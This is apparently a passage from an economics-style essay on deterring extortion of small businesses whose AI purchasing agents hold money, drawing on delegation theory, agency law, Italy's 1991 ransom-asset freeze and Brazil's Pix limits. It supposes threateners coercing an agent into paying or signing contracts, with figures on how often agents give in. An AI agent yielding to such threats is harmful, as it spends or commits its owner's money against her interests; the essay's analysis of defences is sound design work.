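Many legitimate messages look like threats. A lawyer's letter may demand 1,200 dollars within 14 days to avoid a lawsuit. A security researcher may write that the firm's client folder is open to the public and that he will publish the flaw in a month. Tax offices and landlords also set deadlines and name penalties. These are warnings in Schelling's sense, but an agent that looks for a demand, a deadline and a harmful consequence would find all three.

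The owner may lose more from such mistakes than she gains from the filter. Suppose the firm receives four threats a year through its agent, each for 5,000 dollars, and the owner would pay one time in 50. As in the earlier example, a refusal costs her 3,000 dollars on average. The firm also receives two legal letters a year, and the filter wrongly discards one in ten. Each missed letter costs her 3,000 dollars.

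| What the agent does | Yearly loss from threats | Yearly loss from missed letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes threats on | 12,160 dollars | 0 | 12,160 dollars |
| Discards them, and threats continue | 12,000 dollars | 600 dollars | 12,600 dollars |
| Discards them, and threats stop | 0 | 600 dollars | 600 dollars |

The filter is worth having only if threateners know about it and stop sending threats. Otherwise, the owner saves 400 dollars in payments but loses 600 through missed letters. The table also leaves out that a real threat may be the first sign that someone has stolen her files, which her clients would want to know.

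Sending suspicious messages to a person instead of discarding them avoids most of these losses. In a larger company, the security team can read them, forward the lawyer's letter and investigate the theft. A sole owner could ask her lawyer or a friend to do this, and that person could tell her which files the threatener has but leave out the demand and the payment instructions. She could then warn her clients and change her passwords, but could not pay without asking for the original message.

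## Who can lift a limit, how fast, and whether the threatener knows

The design firm's owner can raise her agent's 50 dollar cap from her phone, so the cap doesn't restrain her. Similarly, she can tell her lawyer to hold back an extortionist's message, then call an hour later and ask for it. To restrain her as well as the agent, a limit would have to depend on someone or something she can't quickly overrule, and the threatener would have to know that. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s as "strategic delegation", which means hiring someone to act for you partly to change how others treat you.

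### What a contract with an agent can commit its principal to

In a standard example of delegation, a company's owner pays its manager for sales as well as profit. Rivals who know this expect him to produce a lot, so they produce less. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) generalised this in *Observable Contracts*, proving that if everyone knows the contracts the players have signed with their agents, any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) can become the only equilibrium. That should encourage an owner who wants to keep all her money, but a threatener can use a delegate too, such as a program that publishes the files automatically unless he gets paid, and outcomes that favour him may be just as Pareto optimal.

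Contracts that outsiders can't see are weaker commitments than public ones. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that a hidden contract commits nobody if everyone knows that an ordinary contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He also showed that hidden contracts can work as commitments when those conditions fail. Polo and Tedeschi explain in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* why a published contract that the parties can secretly change may be no better than a hidden one. The other side can't react to a change it doesn't see, so the principal has good reason to make it. A threatener who thinks the owner can secretly raise her agent's cap will therefore give the published cap little weight.

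Even changing a limit openly can defeat its purpose. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a company that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If everyone has the same information, and the company and workers can rewrite the contract once the competitor has arrived, the contract doesn't deter the competitor. If the company or the workers have private information, the contract may still deter the competitor, because the two sides may fail to agree on new terms.

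Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, use a small game to show how this can happen. Put in dollars, it runs as follows:

1. Two people can share 300 dollars. The first proposes either to keep 200 and give the second 100, or the reverse. If she refuses, both get nothing. She would accept 100, so he proposes to keep 200.
2. She hands the decision to an agent. He collects her share, but owes her 200 dollars if he accepts a proposal and 50 if he refuses.
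3. If the first person offers only 100, the agent loses 100 by accepting and 50 by refusing, so he refuses. If the offer is 200, he breaks even by accepting. The first person, expecting this, offers 200.
4. Suppose he offers 100 anyway. The agent and his principal would now both gain from a new contract under which the agent owes her only 75 if he accepts. She would get 75 instead of 50, and he would make 25 instead of losing 50.

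If the principal can see the low offer, she agrees to the new contract, so the first person need not fear the old one. If she can't see it, she may suspect that the offer was 200 and that the agent wants to pocket the difference. She then refuses the new contract, and the commitment can hold.

An owner who receives an unexplained request to raise her agent's cap is in a similar position. She may suspect that a fraudster has tricked the agent, and refuse. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009), a later version of the paper, stresses that the result holds only if she can't check the demand at any stage. An extortionist is happy to let her check, and can attach three of her stolen files to his message as proof.

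Their other example shows that ignorance doesn't always protect the principal. In that game, the agent can propose new terms that suit her whatever the other side has done, so she accepts them without needing to know what it did. Similarly, the design firm's owner might grant a request for a higher cap during a busy month whether or not there was a threat behind it.

Another condition that can preserve a commitment is that the parties can't compensate each other with money. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, Bensaid and Gary-Bobo's *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints* (1993) showed that renegotiable contracts can still serve as commitments in some games of this kind. A co-signer who would break the law by approving a ransom may come close to meeting this condition, since the owner can't easily compensate him for doing so.

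A limit can also hold because changing the contract costs something. Polo and Tedeschi prove that even a tiny cost can be enough to keep a contract in place, provided that it grows with the size of the change and that the principals write the original contract with this in mind. An owner facing extortion needs a much larger cost, and typing in an emailed code takes her only a minute. If she is certain that refusing means publication, which would cost her 15,000 dollars, she would pay any demand below that. If lifting the limit made her forfeit 9,000 dollars, she would still pay up to 6,000, so the demand for 5,000 would succeed. The forfeit would have to be close to 15,000 dollars to leave the threatener nothing worth demanding.

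### Five ways to decide who can lift a limit

If the limit applies only to the agent, the owner can still send the 5,000 dollars from her own bank account. Suppose instead that the limit covers the firm's whole reserve and binds her too, much like a savings account that requires 30 days' notice. The table uses the earlier figures for a threat made directly to her: a demand for 5,000 dollars, a cost of 140 dollars to find and threaten her, and a one-in-ten chance that she pays. The chances for the trustee and the court are guesses.

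| Who can lift the limit | Chance that the threatener gets paid | His average profit | Wait in a genuine emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, at once | 10% | 360 dollars | None |
| The owner, after three days | 10% | 357 dollars, if waiting costs him a dollar a day | Three days |
| The owner and a second person | 1% if they decide independently, 10% if the second follows the owner | −90 or 360 dollars | Until the second person answers |
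| An independent trustee | 0.5% | −115 dollars | Hours or days |
| A court | 0.1% | −135 dollars | Possibly weeks |

Requiring a second person's approval to lift a limit helps only if that person would refuse when the owner would pay. A husband or business partner will often do what the owner asks, particularly when she is frightened, in which case the threatener needs to persuade only her, and she will contact the second person herself.

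Schelling observes that rotating watchmen and policemen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats. A company could do the same by drawing the second approver at random from ten employees for each request. The threatener couldn't know in advance whom to frighten, and a randomly chosen approver is less likely to be the director's friend. Schelling also notes that a buyer who bound himself through bets with many people, instead of one, might make it too expensive for the seller to bring them all into the negotiation. By the same logic, an owner could require signatures from people in several places, although she would need all of them for legitimate payments too.

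A trustee can have different incentives from the owner. Schelling gives the example of a car insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A trustee who manages money for many clients has a similar reason to refuse a ransom. But the trust has to stop the owner from replacing him or changing his instructions at short notice. Otherwise, she can undo the arrangement when threatened, just as Dewatripont's company can renegotiate its contract.

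The owner may also lie to the trustee. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's first game, the principal refuses because she can't see what the agent is doing. A trustee who can't see the threat might instead release 5,000 dollars because the owner says she needs a new printer. He could prevent this by paying the printer's seller directly. A trustee who does this for every expense is close to running the firm's accounts department, and will expect to be paid for that work.

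Of the five, a court is the hardest to persuade quickly. The state has also used court orders to impose this kind of limit, by freezing the money of kidnap victims' families. But an owner whose money is frozen can still borrow from friends or use a credit card. The profits in the table assume that the limit covers every source of money she could reach before the deadline, which few private people could arrange.

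### When waiting costs the threatener something

A raise delay is a fixed wait between a request to lift a limit and the moment it takes effect. Brazil's limits on instant payments include one. The best-known earlier example is the time lock on a bank vault, which Schelling lists among the devices that protect people by taking away their power to comply. The manager can't open the vault before morning, so threatening him at midnight achieves nothing unless the robbers are prepared to stay.

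*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer. The intermediary can break off at any time to renegotiate his contract with the seller, but doing so takes time, and the paper shows that this delay prevents renegotiation from wiping out the whole advantage of delegating. It also finds that delegation gains the seller less when people can search the market more efficiently for someone else to trade with. That finding doesn't carry over to extortion, because a seller wants the buyer to stay, while a threatened owner wants the threatener to leave.

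The same delay can affect two crimes with the same 5,000-dollar demand differently, depending on what each threatener loses or risks by waiting.

Suppose a robber forces a woman in the street to transfer 5,000 dollars from her phone. If victims comply nine times in ten, he expects 4,500 dollars. Each hour he holds her carries a one in 100 chance of a punishment he would pay 100,000 dollars to avoid, so each hour costs him 1,000 dollars on average. A five-hour delay makes the robbery unprofitable, and an overnight delay would cost him about 12,000 dollars.

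In the second case, the sender of the message to the design firm keeps the files on a disk. If storing them and staying hidden costs him a dollar a day, a three-day delay reduces his profit from 360 dollars to 357. The delay would have to last nearly a year to make the threat unprofitable. He can also adapt by giving the owner four days once he knows that she needs three.

Many threats fall between these two. Someone who has taken over the firm's website account may lose it at any time if the owner recovers her password, so he has reason to hurry. Someone who threatens to knock an online shop offline on its busiest weekend can send his message a week early to allow for the delay, but that gives the shop a week to improve its defences. In general, a delay deters threateners whose hold over the victim weakens with time, but the hold that stolen data gives them hardly weakens at all.

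A delay may still help the owner refuse. In three days she can talk to a friend, call the police and learn that paying for a stranger's silence isn't worth the money. If this lowered the chance that she pays from one in 10 to one in 40, the threatener would lose 15 dollars on average. She could also cancel the increase on the second day, and a threatener who isn't holding her captive can't watch her phone.

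The extortionist can use the same three days to apply pressure. Schelling recommends replacing one dreadful threat with harm that grows over time, and notes that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening eviction. An extortionist could publish one client's file each morning until the delay ends. If that raised the chance of payment to one in four, he would earn 1,110 dollars on average, about three times what he would earn if immediate payment were possible. Delaying an increase in the limit might therefore do more harm than good when the threat involves stolen files, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

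A delay of any length should apply only to raising a limit. An owner who notices something odd should be able to lower the limit to zero immediately.

### Genuine emergencies

Owners sometimes need to make large purchases quickly for ordinary reasons. Suppose the firm's server fails every second year, a replacement costs 4,000 dollars, and a three-day wait means 2,000 dollars of lost work. The delay then costs the firm an average of 1,000 dollars a year.

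Suppose the owner receives a serious threat once every four years. As in the earlier examples, she pays 5,000 dollars one time in ten, and each refusal costs her 3,000 dollars on average. A threat then costs her 3,200 dollars on average, or 800 dollars a year, so even a delay that stopped every threat would cost her more than it saved. A firm that received a serious threat every year would save 3,200 dollars a year if the delay worked, which would make the delay worthwhile.

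As a compromise, the owner could keep an emergency reserve that she can spend at once, but threateners would treat the reserve as the cap. In the earlier example, she pays a demand for 1,000 dollars six times in ten. A 1,000 dollar reserve would give the threatener an average profit of 460 dollars, more than he gets now by demanding 5,000. To leave him no profit, the reserve would have to be about 230 dollars, which is too little to buy a server.

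An exception for real emergencies has a different flaw, because the threat itself is a real emergency to the owner. Schelling warns that the other side takes a threat less seriously when the person making it leaves himself a visible loophole, and the same applies to a promise not to give in. If a rule releases the money only when a life is in danger, a threatener who knows the rule knows to threaten a life.

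A better compromise is to list payees. The owner could allow immediate payments of any size to her computer supplier, web host, insurer and a hospital, and impose the three-day delay on adding anyone new. Most emergencies involve payees she could name in advance, and the threatener can't collect from a hospital. A small reserve can cover payees she couldn't name, such as a locksmith in a strange city. She would also need protection against a threatener who is already on the list, such as the supplier with a grievance mentioned earlier.

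No arrangement removes the worst case, in which someone threatens harm that the owner would give everything to prevent, then carries it out because she can't pay. People who accept a limit they can't lift accept some chance of this in return for fewer threats. That may be a reasonable trade for a design firm's files, but it is much harder to recommend for anything that could put a person in danger.

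### Proving that the agent can't pay

These arrangements help only if the threatener knows about them beforehand. Any agent can claim "I am not authorised to pay that", and people who do have the authority often say the same.

An agent's claim about its cap deters a threatener only if he is very sure it is true. As before, an agent with 5,000 dollars gives in to half of all threats, and each threat costs 40 dollars to make. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is lying, he expects to gain 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 − 40 = 210 dollars by threatening it anyway. He gives up only when he is more than 98.4 per cent sure that the claim is true.

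Schelling points out that true statements are easier to prove than false ones. A man can have a reputable doctor confirm his health, or let the other side read his audited accounts. An agent with a real limit can offer similar kinds of evidence, though each proves less than it seems to.

An agent using AP2 reveals only the constraints that apply to a particular purchase. Its signed mandate proves that it may make that purchase, but doesn't show a threatener what it may not do. A mandate for 50 dollars of paper doesn't rule out another for 5,000 dollars of consulting. However, AP2 lets developers define new kinds of constraint and choose which fields an agent can disclose separately, so someone could add a general spending limit that strangers can read.

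The owner can publish a policy on the firm's website that her agent never pays anyone outside a list. The notice reaches threateners before they write, but an owner with no such list can post the same notice. Suppose a bulk sender of threats spends 10 cents per message, and one agent in 20 would pay him 50 dollars if it could. He would do better to ignore the notices if more than one in 25 were false.

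An owner can keep the agent's money in a program on a public blockchain, where anyone can read the code and the balance. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that the most believable commitments may come from mechanisms simple enough for outsiders to see how they work, and a few lines of code that reject payments above 50 dollars would fit that description. A careful reader would also check who can replace the code, because an owner who can replace it in a minute can lift the limit just as fast.

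The wallet company could publish a page confirming an agent's limits and how long an increase takes. The company would lose more by making a false statement than any one customer would. The same essay describes a similar role for a trusted third party that verifies commitments without punishing those who break them, and describes how trust can pass along a chain. The threatener doesn't need to know the owner if he trusts the company and the company knows her wallet.

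All four share a weakness discussed in the essay in connection with AI systems inspecting each other. An agent might let others examine it thoroughly after it has already changed something elsewhere. Similarly, an owner can prove that one wallet has a cap, but not that she has no other wallet. This hardly matters for the design firm, since everyone assumes that a working business has a bank account.

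A notice also has to be easy to find and read. If 40 per cent of agents truthfully advertised that they couldn't pay strangers, a bulk sender would save an average of 4 cents per agent by checking first. Software could probably read a notice for less than that if every notice used the same format and sat in the same place. If each firm chose its own wording and location, checking wouldn't be worth the expense.

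### What disclosure gives away

An owner who announces a $50 cap on her agent's spending deters people who want $5,000 from it, but she also reveals to other extortionists that $50 is the amount to demand.

Disclosing a spending cap also informs honest sellers, who may raise their prices. Schelling's house buyer would secretly pay 20,000 dollars, so he benefits when the seller knows about his 16,000 dollar limit. An agent's cap is usually above the normal price, so disclosing it shows sellers that they could charge more. If an agent with a cap of 50 dollars needs a toner cartridge that normally costs 38, a shop with fixed prices won't change its price, but a seller who prepares individual quotes may offer the cartridge at 49. If the agent places 100 such orders a year and sellers add an average of 3 dollars, disclosure costs the firm 300 dollars a year.

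Announcing the limit can also point a threatener to the owner. If the owner announces that "payments above 50 dollars need my approval", the threatener learns that someone can approve larger payments and that the agent will pass on his message.

An owner can avoid most of these problems by publishing a rule instead of a number. Schelling argues that commitments are usually more convincing when they rest on a principle. A union can hold out for "profit sharing" more easily than for two dollars and seven and a half cents an hour, because nobody believes that the union couldn't accept a little less. An owner could publish the rule "This agent pays only suppliers with whom we already have an account." This shows strangers that they can't collect anything, without revealing anything about prices to suppliers or mentioning anyone who could make an exception. However, the agent can no longer buy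 from a new shop on the spot.

### Promises beyond the agent's authority

Some threateners demand a signature instead of money, and a wallet's spending limit can't stop an agent from signing. Whether the signature binds the owner depends partly on what the other side had reason to believe about the agent's authority, so disclosing a limit can also have legal effects.

The relevant rules come from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes an agent as having power to affect the principal's legal relations, subject to the principal's control (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). An agent has actual authority when the principal gave it this power. It may also have apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent can act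 for the principal. That belief must rest on something the principal did, such as putting someone in charge of a shop.

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a legal person. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that under American law it can still form contracts for its user, and that a court might treat the company operating it as the user's legal agent. They expect apparent authority to matter because people who deal with an AI agent may not know its instructions and have to rely on what they see. A court would look at how the agent's authority had been presented to others, including any disclaimers, and at industry customs.

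Suppose the design firm's owner has told her agent never to accept contracts worth more than 500 dollars in total, and the threatener makes it accept the "image licensing" contract for 400 dollars a month. He would have trouble enforcing the contract himself, because he knows he obtained it by a threat. But he could sell it to a finance company that has never heard of the threat. If the limit was secret, and the agent had been accepting suppliers' terms from the firm's email address for a year, the company could argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. That argument would be much weaker if the firm's website and every email from the agent stated the limit.

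A disclosed limit on contracts can therefore deter in a way that a secret one can't. The agent may still give in and sign, but the threatener gets a document that he will struggle to enforce or sell. Disclosure doesn't help against demands for a false public statement or a client list, which the threatener can use without going to court.

The owner can also lose this protection afterwards. Stern and Greenwood note that a court may ask whether the customer ratified an unauthorised act (approved it after the fact). If the firm's bookkeeping agent pays the first three licensing invoices without anyone looking, the finance company can argue that the firm ratified the contract. Disclosing a limit can also weaken the owner's position. If she announces that her agent may sign contracts of up to 5,000 dollars, she will find it hard to disown one for 4,800.

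Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas to AI agents, and the outcome may differ between countries. Companies are sometimes held to what their software promises. Desai and Riedl mention that Air Canada was held liable after its customer service software promised a price the airline didn't want to offer.

They doubt that agency law is the best way to control AI agents directly, and prefer to use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much of their answer relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. If the firm accepts contracts only through a service that rejects anything above 500 dollars, the agent can't complete a larger contract there, and suppliers who know how the firm accepts contracts can't easily claim that an email was enough. For purchases, AP2's signed mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what each party saw.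 A merchant that holds a mandate for 100 dollars' worth of shoes can hardly claim it thought the agent was free to buy a car.

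## What Italy's freeze on ransom money did

Gangs in Italy had been taking hostages for ransom since the late 1960s. In 1991 a new law required judges to freeze the money of a hostage's family so that kidnappers would have nothing to collect. This applied Schelling's idea of impounded assets, except that the state impounded the money whether or not the family agreed.

Ransom kidnapping was common enough in Italy for the law to matter. In *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 cases between 1968 and 2012, using police records and published case histories. They attribute about two-thirds of the 654 cases they could sort by gang to the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south. Its members often seized people in the rich north and held them more than a thousand kilometres away in Calabria's Aspromonte area.

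### Whose money the law froze

The government issued the rules as a decree in January 1991, and parliament turned it into Law 82/1991 two months later. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), as published by the Corte Suprema di Cassazione, requires a prosecutor who opens a case of kidnapping for ransom to request a freeze, and requires the judge to order it. The freeze covers the assets of the hostage, the hostage's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them. The judge may also freeze the assets of other people, such as a business partner, if there is good reason to think their money could go towards the ransom.

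The freeze lasts up to a year. The judge can renew it, and must lift it once the kidnapping is over. The family can live in its house and run its business, but it needs the judge's permission to sell frozen assets. The judge can give permission in an emergency or for family, professional or business reasons.

The law also tries to close the ways round the freeze:

- Anyone who helps to get a ransom to the kidnappers faces the penalties for helping a criminal secure the proceeds of a crime.
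- Any contract made in order to pay the ransom is void.
- An Italian citizen who buys ransom insurance, even abroad, faces one to three years in prison, and the policy is void.
- Anyone who knows about the kidnapping or the ransom demand and fails to tell the authorities, or delays, faces up to three years in prison.

Close relatives of the hostage cannot be punished for helping to pay or for keeping quiet. A father who borrows the ransom from a colleague and hands it over cannot be prosecuted for it, but a family friend who carries the cash may be. The prosecutor can ask a judge to allow a "controlled" payment, but only to gather important evidence or to identify or catch the kidnappers.

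Fumagalli Carulli (1996), a senator who wanted to change the law, wrote in *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione* that legislators had meant to remove the hostage's exchange value by making the exchange impossible. Before 1991, some magistrates had already been freezing relatives' assets on their own initiative, citing their general duty to stop crimes from having further consequences. The new law required magistrates to freeze the assets of the people closest to the hostage.

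### How families got round it

The freeze starts only when a prosecutor opens a case, so a family that told nobody kept control of its money. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites a practitioner's account in which families responded to the freeze either by not reporting the kidnapping or by asking friends to raise the ransom. The paper adds that a friend or business acquaintance could collect the money secretly. Kidnappers could also avoid the freeze by settling quickly. In an "express" kidnapping, the gang might take the victim to a cash machine and leave within hours, before any judge had heard about it.

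Fumagalli Carulli objected that the freeze enforced the silence kidnappers want and cut the thin link between the family and the gang. She argued that kidnappers often make serious mistakes while haggling over a price, and that these lead the police to them, as happened after the kidnapping of a small girl, Patrizia Tacchella. Her bill would have kept the freeze only as a penalty for people who withheld information from the police. Another bill, printed by the Italian Senate, would have let prosecutors and judges decide case by case. Martelli (1997), in *Abrogazione dell’articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, proposed abolishing the freeze altogether, arguing that it could not help to end kidnapping.

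Families could also get around the freeze through the state. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that people went on paying ransoms after 1991, sometimes with public money. In some earlier cases, government agents, go-betweens and gang members had formed fairly stable networks that settled kidnappings for money. The records are secret, so nobody can say how often this happened, but they find more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before. They also suggest that some of the last kidnappers understood the political value of their hostages and hoped to draw the state's intermediaries into a deal. If so, freezing the family's money shifted part of the ransom demand to the state, a richer payer, much as capping an AI agent's spending shifts an extortionist's demand to the agent's owner.

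The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows how a freeze could affect a hostage's family. Kidnappers seized him in Pavia, northern Italy, in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire, about eight million euros in 2021 money. They lowered the demand to one billion, which the family paid that August. The kidnappers then called this a first instalment and demanded two billion more. A magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, then took charge of freezing the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required it. The demand rose to five billion and fell back to one billion, and attempts to make a second payment failed. In December 1989, armed police wounded and captured one of the gang at a staged handover. Casella escaped a month later, after 743 days in captivity.

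The freeze may have prevented the second payment and may also have added months to the victim's captivity, but one case can't establish either effect. A freeze imposed partway through a kidnapping can't deter that kidnapping, and this family had already shown it was willing to pay.

### Kidnapping was already falling

Kidnappings became rarer after the freeze, as they should have if it deterred kidnappers, but the decline had begun years earlier. Of Barbieri and Mete's 688 cases, 511 happened between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year. The average fell to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994, and most of that decade came before the freeze. A parliamentary inquiry, which counted 672 cases between 1969 and 1998, put the peak at 75 in 1977 and also dated the decline to 1985. After 1994 the crime largely disappeared.

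*Ransom Kidnapping* predicts that a freeze will make kidnapping rarer, at some risk to the hostages. Evidence on the effects of concessions supports the first prediction. Detotto and colleagues cite Brandt and Sandler (2009), who studied hostage-taking by terrorists and estimated that each concession leads to two or three further abductions. If a freeze stopped even some ransoms, it should have prevented later kidnappings as well as the ones it directly foiled.

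Barbieri and Mete nevertheless call the law "a weak explanatory factor". Kidnapping did not stop in 1991, they point out, and families still tried everything to save their relatives. They give more weight to politics. By the late 1980s television had turned the kidnappings into national dramas, and Casella's mother had appeared in chains in the main square of Locri, in Calabria. The governing parties feared for their seats and wanted a visible victory. In their account, the state became much harsher with kidnappers:

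- Police killed an entire gang of four at Luino, in the north, before it could carry out a kidnapping.
- New prison rules denied kidnappers the usual privileges unless they cooperated with the authorities.
- Rival police forces, which had got in each other's way during the Casella case, began to coordinate.

The drug trade also offered the 'Ndrangheta more money for less risk, although Barbieri and Mete think this explains only part of the decline.

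Supporters of the freeze can reasonably argue that it may have contributed to the fall in kidnappings before the 1991 law, since some magistrates were already freezing assets in the 1980s. This remains only a possibility, because the published comparisons don't separate kidnappings that led to an early freeze from those that didn't. If kidnappers already had to reckon with a freeze before 1991, making it compulsory changed less than the date of the law suggests.

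### How long kidnappers held their hostages

Among these studies, the only statistical estimate of the law's effects is of how long kidnappings lasted. Detotto and colleagues model a kidnapper as deciding each day whether to accept the family's current offer, wait for a better one, or give up. While he waits, he has to provide food and guards, and each day the police might find him or the hostage might escape or die.

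For example, suppose a family offers 200,000 euros and can raise 10,000 more each day. If each day carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole ransom and costs 1,000 euros for food and guards, waiting costs the kidnapper about 5,000 euros a day, so he waits. This cost grows with the offer, and he settles at about 450,000 euros, when it reaches 10,000 a day. If a freeze means the family can raise only 3,000 more a day, waiting costs him more than he gains, so he does better to take the 200,000 at once, and the slower fundraising shortens the kidnapping.

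To test this, they collected 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 from books and local newspapers, leaving out 28 in which the hostage died. The kidnappings lasted 57 days on average, and somebody paid a ransom in three-quarters of them. They then estimated how the chance of a kidnapping ending on a given day depended on the hostage's age, sex, home and occupation, the season, recent police successes and the 1991 law.

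In the basic model, the law had no clear effect on how long kidnappings lasted. But Detotto and colleagues noticed that kidnappings had been getting longer for decades. When they allowed for that trend, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it. They also found that kidnappings after 1991 split into two groups, some over within days and others lasting about 200 days on average. They attribute the split to the freeze, which gave both sides a reason to settle before the police found out but slowed down any family that missed that chance.

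This is thin evidence for a strong conclusion, because only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings came after the law, and the threefold difference assumes that kidnappings would otherwise have kept getting longer. That trend lowers the daily chance of release by about 6 per cent a year, so 18 years of it would cancel the law's whole estimated effect. Barbieri and Mete report that the average length of kidnappings across Italy rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, then fell to 74 in the 1990s. They also note that the longest cases came while the state was tightening its policy.

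Detotto and colleagues' second test, of whether the law made express kidnappings more common, is even less reliable. They report a significant effect, but its estimated size is a decimal point followed by 47 zeros, far smaller than its standard error. Their sample also leaves out unreported kidnappings, and the fastest ones are the most likely to be missing. If families responded to the freeze by paying quickly and keeping quiet, the cases that would show this most clearly are not in the data.

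Even if the freeze did shorten kidnappings, the design firm could not expect the same effect, because the man holding its files can wait at almost no expense.

### Deaths, sentences and causes that came together

If a family can't pay, its relative may be released sooner or may never come back. In Barbieri and Mete's data, 79 of 654 hostages died, about one in eight. That share did not change markedly over time, except for a spike in 1989, before the law.

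A change in kidnapping deaths around 1991 could reflect changes in sentencing, the freeze or both. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012 and found that more of them ended in death after parliament raised the penalty for kidnapping. When parliament later raised the penalty for killing a hostage as well, the death rate fell again. A kidnapper who already faces nearly the maximum sentence risks little more by killing a witness. Fumagalli Carulli gave the same reason for leaving the penalty for kidnapping unchanged in her bill.

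The fall in kidnappings is also hard to attribute to the freeze. The law of 1991 combined the compulsory freeze with a ban on insurance, a duty to report and new joint police units. It came within a few years of the shootings at Luino, the stricter prison rules and the growth of the drug trade, while the old party system was collapsing. It also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no Italian region without a freeze to compare. The freeze may have hastened the end of kidnapping, or it may mostly have coincided with it. The evidence does rule out the simplest explanation, that kidnappers stopped because they learned that families couldn't pay.

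### A freeze and a cap compared

Even if the evidence that the freeze worked were strong, it would hardly apply to a spending cap on an AI agent, because the two differ in almost everything that determines whether a threatener can get paid.

| | Italian freeze | Payment cap on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | The owner, usually through a wallet company |
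| Whose money it covers | The hostage's, the spouse's and that of relatives in the same home, and other people's if the judge sees a reason | Only what the agent can spend |
| Whether the person who suffers can lift it | No, though a judge can release money for other needs | Yes, often within minutes |
| Whether offenders know of it | Yes, since it is a published law that applies to every reported case | Usually not before they make the threat |

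The most important difference is that a freeze restricts the money of the person who wants to pay, while a cap on an agent leaves that person free to pay. To match the Italian law, the design firm's cap would have to apply to the owner rather than the agent.

The freeze also means that the people who want to pay the ransom do not control the money. A desperate wife can plead with the judge, but nobody close to him is being held, and the law forbids him to release the money for a ransom except as part of a police operation. An owner who can lift her AI agent's spending cap herself needs no one else's approval.

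The freeze has an advantage on the last point, but it is smaller than it appears. Kidnappers could read the law, but they could also see that ransoms were still being paid.

The cap is better than the freeze in one respect, because it applies before anybody makes a threat. The freeze takes effect only after a prosecutor hears of the kidnapping, so a family may be able to avoid it by keeping quiet, but an owner can't avoid her agent's cap that way.

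### What would come closer for an agent's owner

A closer equivalent to Italy's freeze would be a rule that stops the owner from paying a threatener from her own accounts. Suppose she has a contract with the firm's bank that she can't cancel at short notice. Under it, the bank refuses any payment above a small sum to someone she has never paid before, unless an outsider with nothing to lose from the threat agrees. The rule covers the firm's accounts, her savings and her agent's wallet, and the bank announces that all customers of this kind have the same rule. Like the Italian judge, the outsider can release money for a new server but not for a ransom. The trustees and delays on raising limits described earlier could supply parts of this, if they cover the owner's reserve as well as her agent's allowance.

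Such a rule should apply all the time. If it took effect only when she reported a threat, she would have a reason not to report it, as the Italian family did, and the police would lose a witness.

Some owners would also find ways around the rule. On the earlier figures, the threatener demands 5,000 dollars, spends 140 finding and threatening each owner, and expects one owner in ten to pay. If the rule applies to every owner, but 28 per cent of those who want to pay find another way to do so, he collects an average of 0.1 × 0.28 × 5,000 = 140 dollars per threat and breaks even. The rule therefore has to stop more than 72 per cent of the payments that would otherwise happen before it deters him.

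That would be hard to achieve with a sum this small. Casella's family paid a ransom worth about a million euros, and few people can borrow that much from friends without anyone noticing. Almost anyone can borrow 5,000 dollars, or put it on a credit card that the rule doesn't cover. Small demands are therefore easier to pay despite a freeze, and a threatener who learns of the rule has a reason to demand even less.

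He could also look for another payer, as the last Italian kidnappers may have done by turning to the state. The files he stole from the design firm contain its clients' names, and some of those clients may have more money than the owner and more to hide. The limits on her accounts would not apply to them.

A company can come closer to the Italian arrangement than a private person can. If the finance office decides whether to pay to protect the sales director's secrets, he can't lift the limit himself, and the company can publish the rule. Only a law or a contract he signed in advance could also stop him from paying with his own savings.

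## What caps on forced payments and cash did to robbery and kidnapping

In October 2021 Brazil's central bank limited how much money people could send at night, partly so that kidnappers would gain less by forcing victims to make transfers. This limit resembles a spending cap on an AI agent more closely than Italy's freeze does, because it was in place before any particular crime, allowed a small fixed sum instead of nothing, and applied to the person the kidnappers were holding.

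### What Brazil capped

The limit was mainly a response to crimes involving Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank launched in November 2020. Brazil already had "lightning kidnappings", in which criminals hold someone for a few hours, often in a car, and make her withdraw money. Pix made the crime easier. A São Paulo detective told The Rio Times that driving a victim to a cash machine had been riskier for the criminals, that banks could reverse card payments, and that older transfers took time to arrive.

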